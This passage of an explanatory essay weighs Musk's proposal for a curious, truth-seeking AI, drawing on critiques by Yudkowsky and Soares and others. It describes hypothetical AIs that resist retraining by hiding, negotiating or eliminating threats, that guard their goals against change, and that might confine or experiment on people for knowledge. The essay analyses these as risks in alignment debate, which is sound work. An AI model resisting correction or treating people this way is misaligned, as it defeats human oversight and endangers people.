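A knowledge-seeking agent would also have a reason to resist being switched off. Ring and Orseau consider agents whose program the environment can change. The reward-seeking agent with a delusion box ends up behaving like an agent whose only goal is to survive, since it only needs to keep the box running. Survival isn't enough for the knowledge-seeking agent, because staying intact doesn't teach it anything. But it must still stop the environment from changing its program if it wants to keep choosing its actions intelligently. In the real world, the environment includes engineers who might want to retrain it. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats as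 ways a goal-seeking agent could protect itself, and the same methods could help a knowledge-seeking agent.

### Musk's case for a curious AI

Musk presented his argument in July 2023, when he introduced his AI company xAI in an audio discussion on Twitter. He said he would pause the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if he could, but thought a pause was unrealistic. NBC San Diego reported that he wanted to build an AI that tries to understand the universe, and that he preferred this to explicitly programming morality into it, which requires judgement calls.

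He expected such an AI to be "pro-humanity" because, to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He said the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system, even combined, are probably less interesting than people.

The argument has some force. People are hard to predict and, unlike asteroids, produce languages, technologies and art. Killing them would be irreversible, so an AI that wanted to know as much as possible in the long run would have a reason not to destroy them before it understood them. An AI with no interest in knowledge might not have even this reason.

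Musk also wanted the AI to be truthful. According to a transcript on Readwise, he said it should try to minimise the error between what it thinks is true and what is actually true. This is a different goal from curiosity, and it could conflict with keeping people around. The easiest way to have few false beliefs is to live in a simple world. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent blanks its own screen for this reason, and an AI that couldn't tamper with its sensors might simplify the world itself. People are a large source of unpredictable events, so removing them would make its predictions more accurate. (Musk was speaking informally, and he may have meant that the AI should learn more truths, not just make fewer mistakes.)

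### Does being interesting keep people safe?

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), appreciates Musk's concern about alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what people want, but opposes his plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also reject it. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website for their book about the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

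Musk compares people with asteroids, but a superintelligence could compare them with anything it could build from the same land, energy and materials, such as telescopes, particle accelerators, new forms of life or a society of other AIs. If an AI that wanted only knowledge could learn 1,000 bits a day from a city and 1,500 from a laboratory on the same site, it would build the laboratory. Nobody knows the real numbers, but Musk's argument works only if the AI would learn more from people than from any of the alternatives.

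Even if people were worth studying, the AI might not need many of them. Studying 100 times as many people makes an average only 10 times as precise, so each additional person teaches the AI less. A defender of Musk could answer that people are interesting because of how they live together, and a sample of 10,000 wouldn't show how eight billion people run a world economy. This is a good reply as long as the AI is still learning about the world economy.

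The AI would also want to experiment, because watching people live freely would leave many questions about cause and effect unanswered. An AI that wanted to know how children learn to speak, for example, could find out more by controlling what each child hears from birth. People already treat laboratory mice this way. Scientists find mice interesting enough to breed in large numbers, but they still keep them captive and use them in painful experiments.

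How long an AI stays interested in people depends on how it measures interest. Schmidhuber's 1991 definition treats curiosity as the desire to improve a world model, so people would stop being interesting once the AI's predictions about them stopped improving. The 2013 knowledge-seeking agent has the same limit. If part of human behaviour is too random for any model to predict, that part is worth as little to the agent as television static. An AI that wanted surprise might stay interested in people forever, but static might interest it just as much. Fixing the noisy-TV problem therefore removes one reason an AI might stay interested in people.

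People seem unlikely to keep inventing new things faster than a far more capable AI could learn about them. If they did, the AI wouldn't lose its interest in them, but it would still be free to experiment on them.

Musk's argument therefore suggests that a curious AI would have some reason to keep some people alive, at least for a while. That could make it less dangerous than an AI that cared about neither people nor knowledge, but still far from safe. Making an AI value people's welfare as well as knowledge would be a different proposal, and would require the judgement calls that Musk wanted to avoid.

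### Doing curiosity's work without curiosity

Musk's plan also needs an AI that values knowledge for its own sake. *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, an online post, argues that an intelligent AI won't necessarily do so. Some people expect that it will, because an agent that never investigates anything can't learn. The post replies that this mixes up three things that people call curiosity: a pleasure we value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave us, and a set of useful behaviours. An AI needs the behaviours to learn about the world, but that doesn't mean it will have the drive or value the pleasure.

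In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that minds with different goals won't all end up valuing curiosity as they become more capable. An AI can instead calculate the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do if it finds something out before acting.

Suppose an AI can open one of two doors. One has 10 points behind it and the other has nothing, and the AI doesn't know which is which. If it chooses now, it expects 5 points. If it looks through a window first, it gets 10, so looking is worth 5 points and the AI should do it if the penalty is smaller than that. Now suppose both doors have 10 points behind them, but the rooms have different wallpaper. Looking has no value because it can't change the result, but a curious agent might look at the wallpaper anyway.

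Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could learn from experience how often investigating something odd turns out to be useful. This is their reply to the objection that nobody can calculate the value of a discovery they can't foresee, such as buried treasure found by digging up an odd patch of ground out of pure curiosity. If one in 200 odd patches has hidden something worth 100 points, investigating a patch is worth about 0.5 points on average. The AI should dig when the effort is worth less than that, without having to guess what is there. Yudkowsky and Soares add that human curiosity, which evolved long before science, is a poor guide. For example, students often find the real explanation of lightning duller than stories about Thor.

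Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that lacks curiosity and refuses to acquire it. The AI wants only to make as many titanium cubes as possible. It can foresee that a curious version of itself would enjoy discovery and wouldn't want to change back, but it refuses because that version would spend time on discoveries that don't lead to cubes. They compare curiosity with a drug that makes you feel delighted whenever you open a car door. You already open car doors when you need to get in, and the drug might only make you worse at shopping for groceries.

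An AI that explores as a means to another goal can also stop exploring. In another of their examples, an AI wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It uses up a whole galaxy trying different recipes, then turns all the other galaxies it can reach into the best cheesecake it found and never tries anything new again. If an AI like this studied people, it would stop when knowing more about them no longer helped with its goal.

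### Will training make AIs curious anyway?

In a long comment on the post about the benefits of curiosity, the writer Gwern argues that agents learn to explore wherever exploring increases their reward, and don't where it doesn't. He lists the conditions under which curiosity pays for an animal:

- Its surroundings contain new things that evolution couldn't prepare it for, but aren't so chaotic that learning is useless.
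- It can do something with what it learns.
- It has a memory and lives long enough to benefit.

Plants fail the second condition, and old animals have less time to benefit than young ones.

Many AIs don't have an animal's limits. A kitten has to play because it can't inherit an adult cat's skills, but a robot cat could start with a copy of a trained network. Robots could also share their experience, so none of them would need to be curious. Each robot could stick to one theory of the world until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the group would still explore well because the shared network would learn from every result.

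Aslanides and colleagues tested something similar with a single agent. Using Thompson sampling, the agent picked one possible world at random, weighted by its beliefs, acted for a while as if that world were real, and then picked again. It usually did worse than an agent that considered all the possible worlds at once, partly because it often pursued a goal too far away for it to plan a route. The gap was smaller when both agents had the same computing time. The test shows that committing to one theory can hurt an agent's performance, but it doesn't refute Gwern, who was describing a large group of robots in which some losses are acceptable.

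Language-model agents fit Gwern's account fairly well, since they can explore games without a curiosity reward. Montezuma's Revenge fits less well, because exploring leads to reward there, but the reward was too sparse for agents to learn this. Gwern answers that AIs can get the missing experience elsewhere, such as from simulations or the huge amount of video people have recorded of themselves doing foolish things.

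Another commenter on the same post raises probably the strongest objection. A superintelligence may be able to plan its way to curious behaviour, but developers first have to train it from something much less capable. Curiosity rewards are effective for this because they let an agent improve through free play. The commenter therefore expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives unless developers make a considerable effort to leave them out.

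Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this. They say an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires related to gathering information. But they think even an AI that starts with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation.

That last step seems to conflict with their own example of the titanium cubes. The AI in that example protects its goal because it foresees that changing the goal would mean fewer cubes. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake would foresee that losing its curiosity would mean fewer discoveries, so it should protect its curiosity in the same way. It would replace its curiosity only if it regarded it as a tool for something else. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote, where they say the pressure towards efficiency applies to AIs that don't otherwise prefer to be curious. Their argument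 is convincing for an AI that never valued discovery, but it doesn't show that an AI trained to value discovery would stop valuing it.

Even if training did produce a lasting drive, developers couldn't count on it being an interest in people. The curiosity of agents trained with random network distillation, for example, often drew them to dangerous objects. An AI's drive would depend on what its training happened to reward, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to look very different from human curiosity.
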